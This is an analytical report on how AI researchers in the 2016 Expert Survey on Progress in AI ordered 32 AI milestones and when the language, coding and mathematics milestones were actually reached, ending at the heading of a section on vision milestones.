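# Expert predictions of the order of AI milestones compared with the actual order

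## What were AI researchers asked, and how is a predicted order read from their answers?

Since 2016, AI researchers have answered a series of surveys about when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as translating a text, winning at poker or proving a theorem. Each answer is a date, so the answers together imply an order. Machines can now do a good number of these tasks, so the predicted order can be compared with the actual one. In the first survey, for example, respondents gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee within 5.6 years, and of writing a history essay that would earn high marks in high school within 9.6 years. They therefore expected machines to be able to fold laundry four years before they could write the essay.

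Those figures come from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran with academics at Oxford and Yale. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine-learning research. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and one respondent in ten received $250 for finishing it.

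The respondents worked in machine learning, 82% of them in academia. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that this group might not represent AI as a whole, and suggested that future surveys include roboticists. That concern seems fair, since the list of milestones includes physical tasks involving laundry, LEGO and a foot race. They found that roboticists in another survey gave similar dates for human-level AI, but noted that the two groups could still differ on other questions.

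Each survey respondent saw a random four of the 32 tasks, or milestones, and nobody was asked to rank them. Each milestone received between 24 answers (StarCraft) and 52 (working out the physical laws of a virtual world). The answers total 1,200, or about 300 people at four answers each. If every milestone was equally likely to be chosen, each respondent had about a 1 in 83 chance of seeing both the laundry and the essay question, so perhaps three or four people answered both. An analyst therefore has to put the predicted order together afterwards from the answers of mostly different people.

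### What "feasible" means

Researchers were asked when each task would be "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines a task as feasible once at least one of the labs with the most money and staff would need less than a year to get a machine to do it. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would want to.

So the forecasts are about what the technology allows, and a task can be feasible for years without anyone doing it. A lab might have the money and staff to build a robot that outruns the best human runners over five kilometres of city streets, but no reason to build it. AI Impacts kept the same feasibility test and the same 32 tasks in its later rounds. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept every task, including any they thought machines had already managed.

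### Two ways of asking

Respondents saw the question in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing they said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing they gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper puts the middle period at 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

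For someone with settled beliefs, the two forms are equivalent, since both pick out points on the same rising curve of probability over time. But respondents gave quite different answers depending on the form. For the essay, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was a 50% chance in 7 years, while the median answer in the fixed-years framing was only 25% at 10 years and 50% at 20. The gap was wider still for the task of beating the best Go players after training on no more games than a human professional has played.

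One group of respondents gave that a 50% chance of happening within 8.5 years. The other group gave it a 10% chance within ten years and only a 60% chance within fifty.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the medians for each framing and describes the fixed-years answers as consistently later. This is only roughly true for the milestones. Fifteen of them have a fixed-probabilities median of exactly ten years, so if the two framings agreed, the fixed-years group would give each a 50% chance within ten years. That group gave less than 50% for seven of the fifteen, exactly 50% for five, and more than 50% for three (LEGO, transcribing speech and imitating a pop singer). Levermore (2023), who graded the forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also found exceptions in a sample of ten.

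The change in framing delays some tasks more than others, so some pairs change places. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the essay (7 years) comes before assembling any LEGO set (10 years). In the fixed-years framing, LEGO has a 57.5% chance within ten years and the essay 25%, so LEGO comes first. Laundry stays ahead of the essay in both framings, but by only a year and a half in the fixed-probabilities framing.

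### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which framing was more accurate, so they averaged the two. To do that they first had to turn each person's three answers into a full curve. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

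Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey and $F(t)$ is the probability that the task is feasible by then. The number $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent, they chose the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Then they averaged the curves year by year. The predicted year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%.

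Suppose that only two people had answered the essay question, each giving the median answers from a different framing. The first gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% at 2, 7 and 15 years. A curve with $k=2$ and $\theta=4.2$ roughly fits these answers, with 8%, 50% and 87%. The second gives 25%, 50% and 90% at 10, 20 and 50 years, and a curve with $k=1.5$ and $\theta=17$ fits about as well. By year 11 the first curve has reached 74% and the second 27%, so their average crosses 50% at about 11 years, earlier than the 13.5-year midpoint between the two medians. Averaging probabilities moves the result towards the forecast of whoever expects the task soon and is fairly sure of it, which helps explain how the real combined figure can be as low as 9.6 years.

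The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits among the 2023 answers, but in the worst of them the curve missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. When he used curves that match all three points, the combined forecasts hardly changed. The same probably holds for the milestones, though his tests covered only human-level AI and whole occupations.

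How the curves are combined matters more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the 2016 answers by taking the median $k$ and the median $\theta$ across respondents, which gives less weight to outliers. The date for a machine-written best-seller moved from 2049 to 2059, and the date for outperforming professional testers on every Atari game moved from 2025 to late 2033, while the date for poker moved by only about a year. Shifts this uneven are enough to change the order in the middle of the list, even though the answers are the same.

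### The 2016 order

The table below lists all 32 milestones in order of their combined estimates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The predicted year is 2016 plus the combined estimate, rounded. The last two columns show the median answers from each framing.

| Milestone | Answers | Combined estimate (years) | Predicted year | Fixed-probabilities: years to a 50% chance | Fixed-years: chance within 10 years |
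|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 39 | 3.0 | 2019 | 4 | 90% |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 | 2020 | 3 | 70% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from screen video | 24 | 6.0 | 2022 | 5 | 70% |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 44 | 6.2 | 2022 | 5 | 50% |
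| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 33 | 6.6 | 2023 | 5 | 40% |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert, using the internet | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 | 5 | 50% |
| Group images of kinds of object not seen in training | 29 | 7.4 | 2023 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a person | 33 | 7.8 | 2024 | 10 | 65% |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8.0 | 2024 | 7 | 50% |
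| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 | 6 | 40% |
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 36 | 8.2 | 2024 | 10 | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 35 | 8.4 | 2024 | 10 | 57.5% |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 | 2025 | 10 | 50% |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 43 | 9.0 | 2025 | 10 | 50% |
| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 32 | 9.4 | 2025 | 8 | 25% |
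| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 | 7 | 25% |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, using the internet | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 | 10 | 50% |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 38 | 10.0 | 2026 | 10 | 30% |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 47 | 10.0 | 2026 | 10 | 40% |
| Explain its own game moves to a layman | 38 | 10.2 | 2026 | 10 | 30% |
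| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 41 | 10.8 | 2027 | 10 | 60% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 38 | 11.4 | 2027 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Re-create a filmed scene from a new angle | 42 | 11.6 | 2028 | 10 | 50% |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 28 | 11.8 | 2028 | 10 | 30% |
| Play a random game at novice level within 10 minutes | 44 | 12.4 | 2028 | 10 | 25% |
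| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 52 | 14.8 | 2031 | 10 | 20% |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 35 | 16.6 | 2033 | 20 | 20% |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 27 | 33.0 | 2049 | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 | 35 | 5% |
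| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 | 50 | 5% |

The order is much more certain at the ends of this list than in the middle. Angry Birds and poker are early however the answers are read, and the best-seller, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems come more than fifteen years after everything else. In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) counted four tasks that the median respondent did not expect within ten years under either framing: those three and the newly discovered language. Between the two ends, twenty milestones fall within about five years of each other, from 7.2 to 12.4 years, and each estimate is based on a few dozen answers. The 0.2-year gap between the essay and open-ended questions is therefore weak evidence that respondents expected the essay first.

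The table also shows why sources give different dates for the same task. The predicted date for the essay is 2026 on the combined estimate, 2023 on the fixed-probabilities medians, and 2036 if one uses the point at which the median fixed-years respondent reached 50%. Sources also differ in what they mean by "median", which is the 50% point of the averaged curve in the 2017 paper and the middle respondent's answer in AI Impacts' tables. Levermore graded the fixed-probabilities medians, so the order he assessed differed slightly from the order in the paper.

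The paper's best-known chart can also mislead, because it puts some of these milestones on the same timeline as whole occupations, such as truck driver, which came from a separate set of questions. AI Impacts warns that an occupation should come later than a narrow task with a similar name, so the chart doesn't show whether, say, AI research is harder than mathematics research.

### Fifteen tasks at ten years

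In the fixed-probabilities column, 15 of the 32 medians are exactly 10 years, including those for transcribing speech, assembling LEGO, writing Python, running a city race, composing a hit song and discovering the laws of a simulated world. This measure does not order those 15 milestones relative to one another, so 105 of the 496 possible pairs of milestones are tied at 10 years.

The other answers for these tasks look much the same. For thirteen of the fifteen, the median answer is 5 years for a 10% chance and either 15 or 20 years for a 90% chance. It would be too strong to conclude that respondents had carefully judged thirteen very different problems to be equally hard.

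A more likely explanation is that people who type in a number of years tend to choose round ones, such as 5, 10 or 20. With only a dozen or two answers per task in each framing, the median will often be a round number.

The fixed-years respondents distinguished between these fifteen tasks. The chances they gave of each being achieved within ten years range from 65% for transcription to 20% for the virtual world's laws. Those two are also the earliest and latest of the fifteen in the combined estimates, at 7.8 and 14.8 years. Much of the order in the middle of the combined list therefore seems to come from half of the respondents. Anyone testing the predictions against events must choose between a list with many ties and a list whose finer distinctions are weak.

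### Deciding when a milestone has fallen

The comparison also requires a date for each achievement, which is hard to determine because most of the tasks contain several conditions. The StarCraft system must beat the best human players at least half the time while working from a video of the screen. The table in the 2017 paper cuts off after "at least 50", so the video condition appears only in the questionnaire. The theorem-proving system must work routinely and autonomously, reach the standard of top journals, and come up with the theorems as well as the proofs.

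This report grades each milestone under a strict rule and a lenient one, which gives a range of results. Under the strict rule, a milestone counts as reached only when a publicly shown system has met every condition in the wording. The lenient rule allows one condition to be unmet or untested. A robot that folds shirts neatly but slowly fails the strict rule and passes the lenient one, as does a program that beats the best StarCraft players but takes its information directly from the game software.

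The lenient rule relaxes some tasks more than others. Waiving speed removes about half of the laundry task, while waiving one condition of the theorem task leaves most of it in place. Some milestones also require a hypothetical judgment. For example, a song must be "good enough" to reach the Top 40, so unless a machine-made song actually charts, someone has to judge whether it would.

Both rules depend on public evidence, whereas the forecasts were about feasibility. Levermore points out that a task can be feasible before anyone does it, and that a lab may do it without telling anyone. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date. The definition also implies that a task became feasible at least about a year before it was done, because a lab that finishes a system today had less than a year of work left throughout the past twelve months. Levermore allowed for this when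 he graded the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, by counting only those for the first five and a half years.

The delay between a milestone becoming feasible and being publicly achieved probably varies, since companies have strong reason to demonstrate a good translator quickly and little reason to enter a robot in a street race. This can change the order of milestones, which a constant delay would not do. For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", so that outsiders could tell whether a forecast had come true. The 2016 survey asked about feasibility, so grading some of its forecasts requires judgement. Levermore estimated that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached by early 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 15.

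## When did AI reach the language, coding and mathematics milestones?

Fifteen of the 32 milestones concern language, code or mathematics, and two people graded all of them in 2023. Levermore judged that six had been reached by February 2023: transcription, sorting, simple Python and the three kinds of question answering. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), dated the same six to 2021 or 2022 and also counted the history essay as reached. Neither thought a machine could match the best Putnam entrants or prove publishable theorems, two judgments that now need revisiting.

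The grades for banking and speech are less certain than those for mathematics, and may be out of date. Anyone can download the machine-written proofs and check them, but most of what outsiders know about telephone banking comes from companies describing their own products.

### Code and sorting

The Python milestone requires "concise, efficient, human-readable" code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system is given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. In 2021, the year Alexander gives for this milestone, OpenAI showed Codex, a language model that wrote short Python functions from a description.

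Codex had seen many human-written quicksorts in training, but "given only" more naturally refers to what the system receives along with the task. If the phrase also covered training data, every language model trained on the public internet would fail the milestone. The date therefore remains 2021 under both the strict and the lenient rule.

The sorting milestone is harder to grade. To meet it, a system must learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Alexander's date of 2022 seems to be based on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. He reports that his judges credited ChatGPT with five new milestones, and the forecasts he quotes for those five match the ones for sorting, the three kinds of question answering and explaining game moves.

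ChatGPT can write a program that sorts a list of any length, but it was trained on a great many such programs, so it seems to fail the one condition that made the task difficult, which was that the system not be given the solution. Waiving that condition entirely would date the milestone to before the survey, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes in its description of the task that an earlier kind of neural network could already sort long lists after training on step-by-step records of a sorting program. The lenient date of 2022 holds only if reading about sorting in general text does not count as being given the solution, and it is probably the weakest date in this group. Under the strict rule, the milestone has not yet been reached.

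### Three kinds of question answering

Two of these milestones concern "easily Googleable" questions. One covers short facts, such as the number of lizard species in Great Britain, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as when home insurance pays for a new roof. Both require the machine to find the answer on the internet and do better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access.

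Levermore and Alexander both counted these milestones as reached, but ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. OpenAI had already shown a system that could, a language model with a text-based browser called WebGPT. In December 2021, OpenAI reported that evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. The demonstrators used the same browser, and the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

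The lenient date of 2022 seems fair, because by then a leading lab had both a good conversational model and a working way to connect one to the web. This evidence doesn't settle the strict grade, because the WebGPT demonstrators were not specialists in the topics. A proper test would put each question to a specialist who could also search the web.

The remaining milestone requires only "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct or how safe it is to see a chiropractor. The AI does not have to search or outperform an expert. ChatGPT met this milestone in 2022 under either rule.

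### The history essay

The history essay milestone requires an essay that would get high grades in a high-school history class and "pass plagiarism detectors". The survey's example asks how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Levermore thought in February 2023 that no machine had written such an essay. Alexander dates the milestone to 2023 in his table, but says in his opening paragraphs that AI began writing such essays in 2022.

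Some of the best evidence on history comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 4. OpenAI hired people with experience of grading the exam's essays, but the exam also includes multiple-choice questions, so a top mark doesn't prove that the essays were excellent. GPT-4 scored only 2 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams, which also rely heavily on essays.

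A 2023 study of essays alone, by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, suggests otherwise. Teachers rated essays on 90 topics, some written by students and some by ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks, and the GPT-4 version scored highest. These were argumentative essays rather than history essays, and most of the students were not native English speakers, which made them easier to beat. Still, given this result and the history exam, GPT-4 could probably get a high grade from a high-school history teacher.

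Whether AI has met the plagiarism condition depends on what counts as a detector. In 2016 it meant software that compares an essay with a large database of existing text. ChatGPT mostly composes new sentences, so such software usually finds few matches. In early 2023, Mohammad Khalil and Erkan Er ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two of these programs, and 40 were rated largely original.

Schools have since bought a different kind of detector, which looks for signs that a machine wrote the text. Including these detectors would make the condition harder to meet, though not always by much. OpenAI's own detector caught about a quarter of machine-written text, and the company withdrew it after six months. It seems wrong to judge a 2016 milestone by a test that people invented in response to AI reaching it. If the condition is read as it was meant in 2016, the strict date is 2023, with GPT-4. The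 lenient date is 2022, because ChatGPT could already write original essays of a decent standard and only the "high grades" part was in doubt.

### Speech and telephone banking

The transcription milestone requires a machine to transcribe speech in a variety of accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person. The obvious candidate is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Levermore counted the milestone as reached. Alexander's first table gives 2022 as the date, but his two later tables show the milestone as unreached.

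OpenAI found Whisper close to professional transcribers on a small set of recordings. It tested noise separately, and there compared Whisper only with other programs. The milestone's wording requires accents, noise and human listeners in the same test. On a lenient reading, AI reached the milestone in 2022. On a strict reading the date is unresolved, though Whisper may well have met the standard, since a typical person is not a very high one.

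Reading aloud has a much higher standard, because an expert listener must be unable to tell the machine's recording from a voice actor's. Neither grader thought machines had met it by 2023. In 2025 Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that members of the public judged computer-made clones of particular voices to be real almost as often as they did genuine recordings. An expert listening to a whole passage for an actor's pacing and expression could probably identify more of the clones. The lenient date is therefore 2025, and the strict grade remains open.

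Telephone banking has the least certain date of the fifteen milestones. The machine must serve callers as well as human operators do without annoying them more, including on one-off requests such as explaining part of the bank's website. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. If that claim had held up, the milestone would date to 2024 under the lenient rule, because the assistant would have met every requirement except working by telephone.

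In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. The same year Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced a voice bot on its phone lines, reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs. The public evidence therefore falls short on quality as well as on the channel, so the milestone fails both rules for now. Neither case shows that the task is infeasible, since a bank may run a worse system than a leading lab could build.

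### Translation

To meet the main translation milestone, a machine only has to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill at translating. However, it must do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones like Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

Researchers rarely test machines against such amateurs. They usually compare programs with one another or with professionals, who are harder to match. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news, but other researchers found that raters who read whole documents instead of single sentences still preferred the human translations.

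A 2024 comparison by Jianhao Yan and colleagues is closer to the test the milestone requires, because it sorted the human translators by experience. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the senior ones. A junior professional should be at least as good as an untrained bilingual, so GPT-4 probably met the milestone's standard on the material tested. The material covered three language pairs (Chinese–English, Russian–English and Chinese–Hindi) and three subject areas. GPT-4 did worse where less training text exists, which weakens the case that it met the milestone, because the milestone includes most popular languages.

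The annual WMT machine translation competition is a broader test. Its 2024 round had eleven language pairs, including English into Czech, Chinese, Hindi and Icelandic, and human raters marked the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, ranked first or joint first in nine of them. The organisers nevertheless stated in the title of their findings that machine translation was not solved yet. The round did not include Arabic or compare the systems with amateur translators.

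On a lenient reading, the best date for this milestone is GPT-4's release in 2023, although the comparison with amateurs remains untested. A strict reading would require a test in which bilingual people with no training translate the same varied texts as the model in a dozen or more languages, and neither of these evaluations included one.

The other two translation milestones involve learning from very little material. One requires translating a text in a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could, using a single document that exists in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. The closest public result is from 2024, when Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from materials in its prompt. It translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Those materials included a grammar book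 and a dictionary, which help far more than one parallel text, and the comparison was with one learner rather than a team of experts. The result leaves at least two conditions unmet, so it fails the lenient rule as well.

The last milestone is translating speech in a new language when the only material available in that language is films with subtitles in the same language. The subtitles link sounds to written words, but not to English, so the machine would have to infer meanings from the pictures and from other languages it has learned. Ordinary speech translators are not evidence that this is possible, because they learn from translated examples. Labs that have translated examples have little reason to leave them out, so the task may have become feasible without anyone demonstrating it. The public evidence satisfies neither rule.

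### The laws of a virtual world

This milestone requires a machine to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey's example, an agent in a game engine does its own experiments and works out Newton's laws.

Programs could recover equations of motion from recorded data well before 2016, so this milestone is meaningful only if the machine has to choose and run the experiments itself. As with sorting, that one condition accounts for most of the difficulty. In NewtonBench, a test that Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, language models set the inputs of a simulated physical system, observe the results and propose a formula. The researchers altered the familiar laws so that a model could not simply recite them. The best models recovered many of the simpler laws but did much worse as the systems grew more complicated.

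A set of adjustable inputs barely counts as a virtual world, and a formula for one quantity is less than the full equations of motion. If these count as a single shortfall, which is generous, the lenient date is 2025, while the strict grade is still open.

### The Putnam competition

In the William Lowell Putnam competition, undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico attempt twelve problems worth ten points each. The milestone is for an AI to perform as well as the best contestants.

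In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its language model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best student got 90. The model solved eleven problems completely and the other with minor errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes proofs, looks for faults in them and rewrites them.

The method used a lot of computing power. For each problem, the model started with 64 attempted proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best attempts for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then assessed the highest-scoring proofs, so the results did not rely only on the model's own grading. However, the 2024 problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data could have included some of them or their solutions.

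That worry doesn't apply to the 2025 Putnam exam, because the start-up Axiom got the problems from an official proctor as each half began on 6 December 2025. Its system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. It solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the exam, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), and the other four in the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

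Having to write proofs in Lean also made the job harder. For one problem about permutations, Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver used the same idea, which a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver needed 2,054 lines of code and 518 minutes to write it out in Lean. But it found a proof in five hours for another problem that nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve.

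Under exam conditions, AxiomProver would probably have scored below the best student. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives a top score of 110 among 4,335 students and a median of 2. AxiomProver's twelve complete proofs would be worth 120 points, but it finished only eight in time, which would be worth 80 plus any partial credit for the rest.

The Putnam milestone has no stated time limit. The laundry milestone includes the words "as fast", which suggests that the survey's designers specified speed when they wanted it. They also described the Putnam by the difficulty of its questions. If the time limit doesn't count, AxiomProver passes even the strict rule in 2025, with problems it cannot have seen and proofs that anyone can check. For readers who count the six-hour limit as part of the competition, 2025 is only the lenient date. Either way,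 AI reached the milestone about 25 years before the predicted year of 2050.

### Publishable theorems

The theorem milestone is for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". This still seemed some way off in late 2025. That October, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

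Real results followed within months. AxiomProver proved the main new theorem in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), given only a statement of it in ordinary language. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions*, which followed in July 2026, mathematicians supplied a file with three theorems, AxiomProver found and checked the proofs, and the mathematicians wrote the paper. AxiomProver found the proofs autonomously in both cases, but people had come up with the theorems.

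A bigger result came on 20 May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, but one result is not enough to count as "routinely". In June, publicly available models tried the second round of First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians devised as a test. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* says that the models produced large amounts of garbage, from which people had to pick out the good parts.

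#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one problem in eleven, a very high rate for open research problems. Each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

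All this counts as "routinely" only if most of the results are right. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to the website Retraction Watch, cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

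Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it mostly reflects errors that were quick to find. The results without Lean proofs will take much longer to check. If the 42% holds across the families, about 150 families of computer-checked results would remain even if all the others turned out to be wrong, and that would be routine by any ordinary standard.

The computer confirms that a Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. For example, OpenAI's best-known claim, announced in September 2026, is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof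 did not correspond to the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

#### Who chose the theorems?

The model appears to have found the proofs itself, but OpenAI did not release the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes also alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. After an earlier batch of ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so their complaint is more about credit than evidence that people did the proving.

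"Generating the theorems" is the hardest condition to assess. OpenAI gave the model the problems, many of which were famous questions that mathematicians had asked decades ago. On a simple reading, the model therefore did not generate the theorems it proved.

But an open question often doesn't specify the whole theorem that answers it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is at most 9/4. Mathematicians had long asked how low this exponent could go. Someone can ask a model that question without knowing that 9/4 is attainable, so the model presumably came up with the 9/4 figure.

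Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. The magazine asked OpenAI about this and got no answer, Infobae reports. If OpenAI confirmed that the model had chosen many of the questions, the case for a strict pass would be much stronger.

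#### Would a top journal publish them?

Top journals often take a year or more to review a paper, so work released in October could hardly have completed review by the end of November. But the milestone requires only that the work be "publishable", and some of the claimed results would almost certainly meet that standard if correct. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

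Some mathematicians criticised the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the one on a favourite problem of his. A journal might well ask for such papers to be rewritten, but this should matter little because the milestone is about whether the theorems are publishable, not how well they are written up.

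Later results have had somewhat more scrutiny. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, the first half of another of the million-dollar problems. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

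On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent checking programs confirmed Anthropic's proof, though no full review by mathematicians was on public record. Two companies reached the same result, which suggests that the ability is not limited to one model.

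The lenient date is therefore 2026, about 33 years earlier than predicted, although the condition that AI generate theorems remains untested. This date assumes that a large share of the results hold up, which the Lean proofs make likely but not certain. The strict grade remains undecided until someone shows a system that chooses its own questions and regularly produces results of this standard.

### Predicted and actual years

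The table lists the fifteen milestones by predicted year. "Open" means that the public evidence above does not meet the rule.

| Milestone | Predicted year | Strict | Lenient | System behind the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort much longer lists | 2022 | Open | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 2023 | Open | 2022 | ChatGPT, with WebGPT for search |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | Open | 2022 | Whisper |
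| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Open | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2024 | Open | Open | None |
| Write simple Python | 2024 | 2021 | 2021 | Codex |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Open | 2025 | Cloned voices |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2022 | GPT-4 (strict), ChatGPT (lenient) |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Open | 2022 | ChatGPT, with WebGPT for search |
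| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | Open | Open | None |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world | 2031 | Open | 2025 | Language models on NewtonBench |
| Translate a new language from one parallel text | 2033 | Open | Open | None |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | 2025 | AxiomProver |
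| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | Open | 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model |

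## When did AI reach the vision, game, robot and creative milestones?

The other seventeen milestones involve images, games, robots, songs and fiction. Levermore and Alexander agreed in early 2023 that machines had reached only four of them: winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, re-creating a filmed scene from a new angle, and explaining game moves. Machines have since reached several more, including winning a foot race, which respondents expected in 2028. They still haven't reached the laundry and Angry Birds milestones, which respondents expected to be among the first.

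### Images and video

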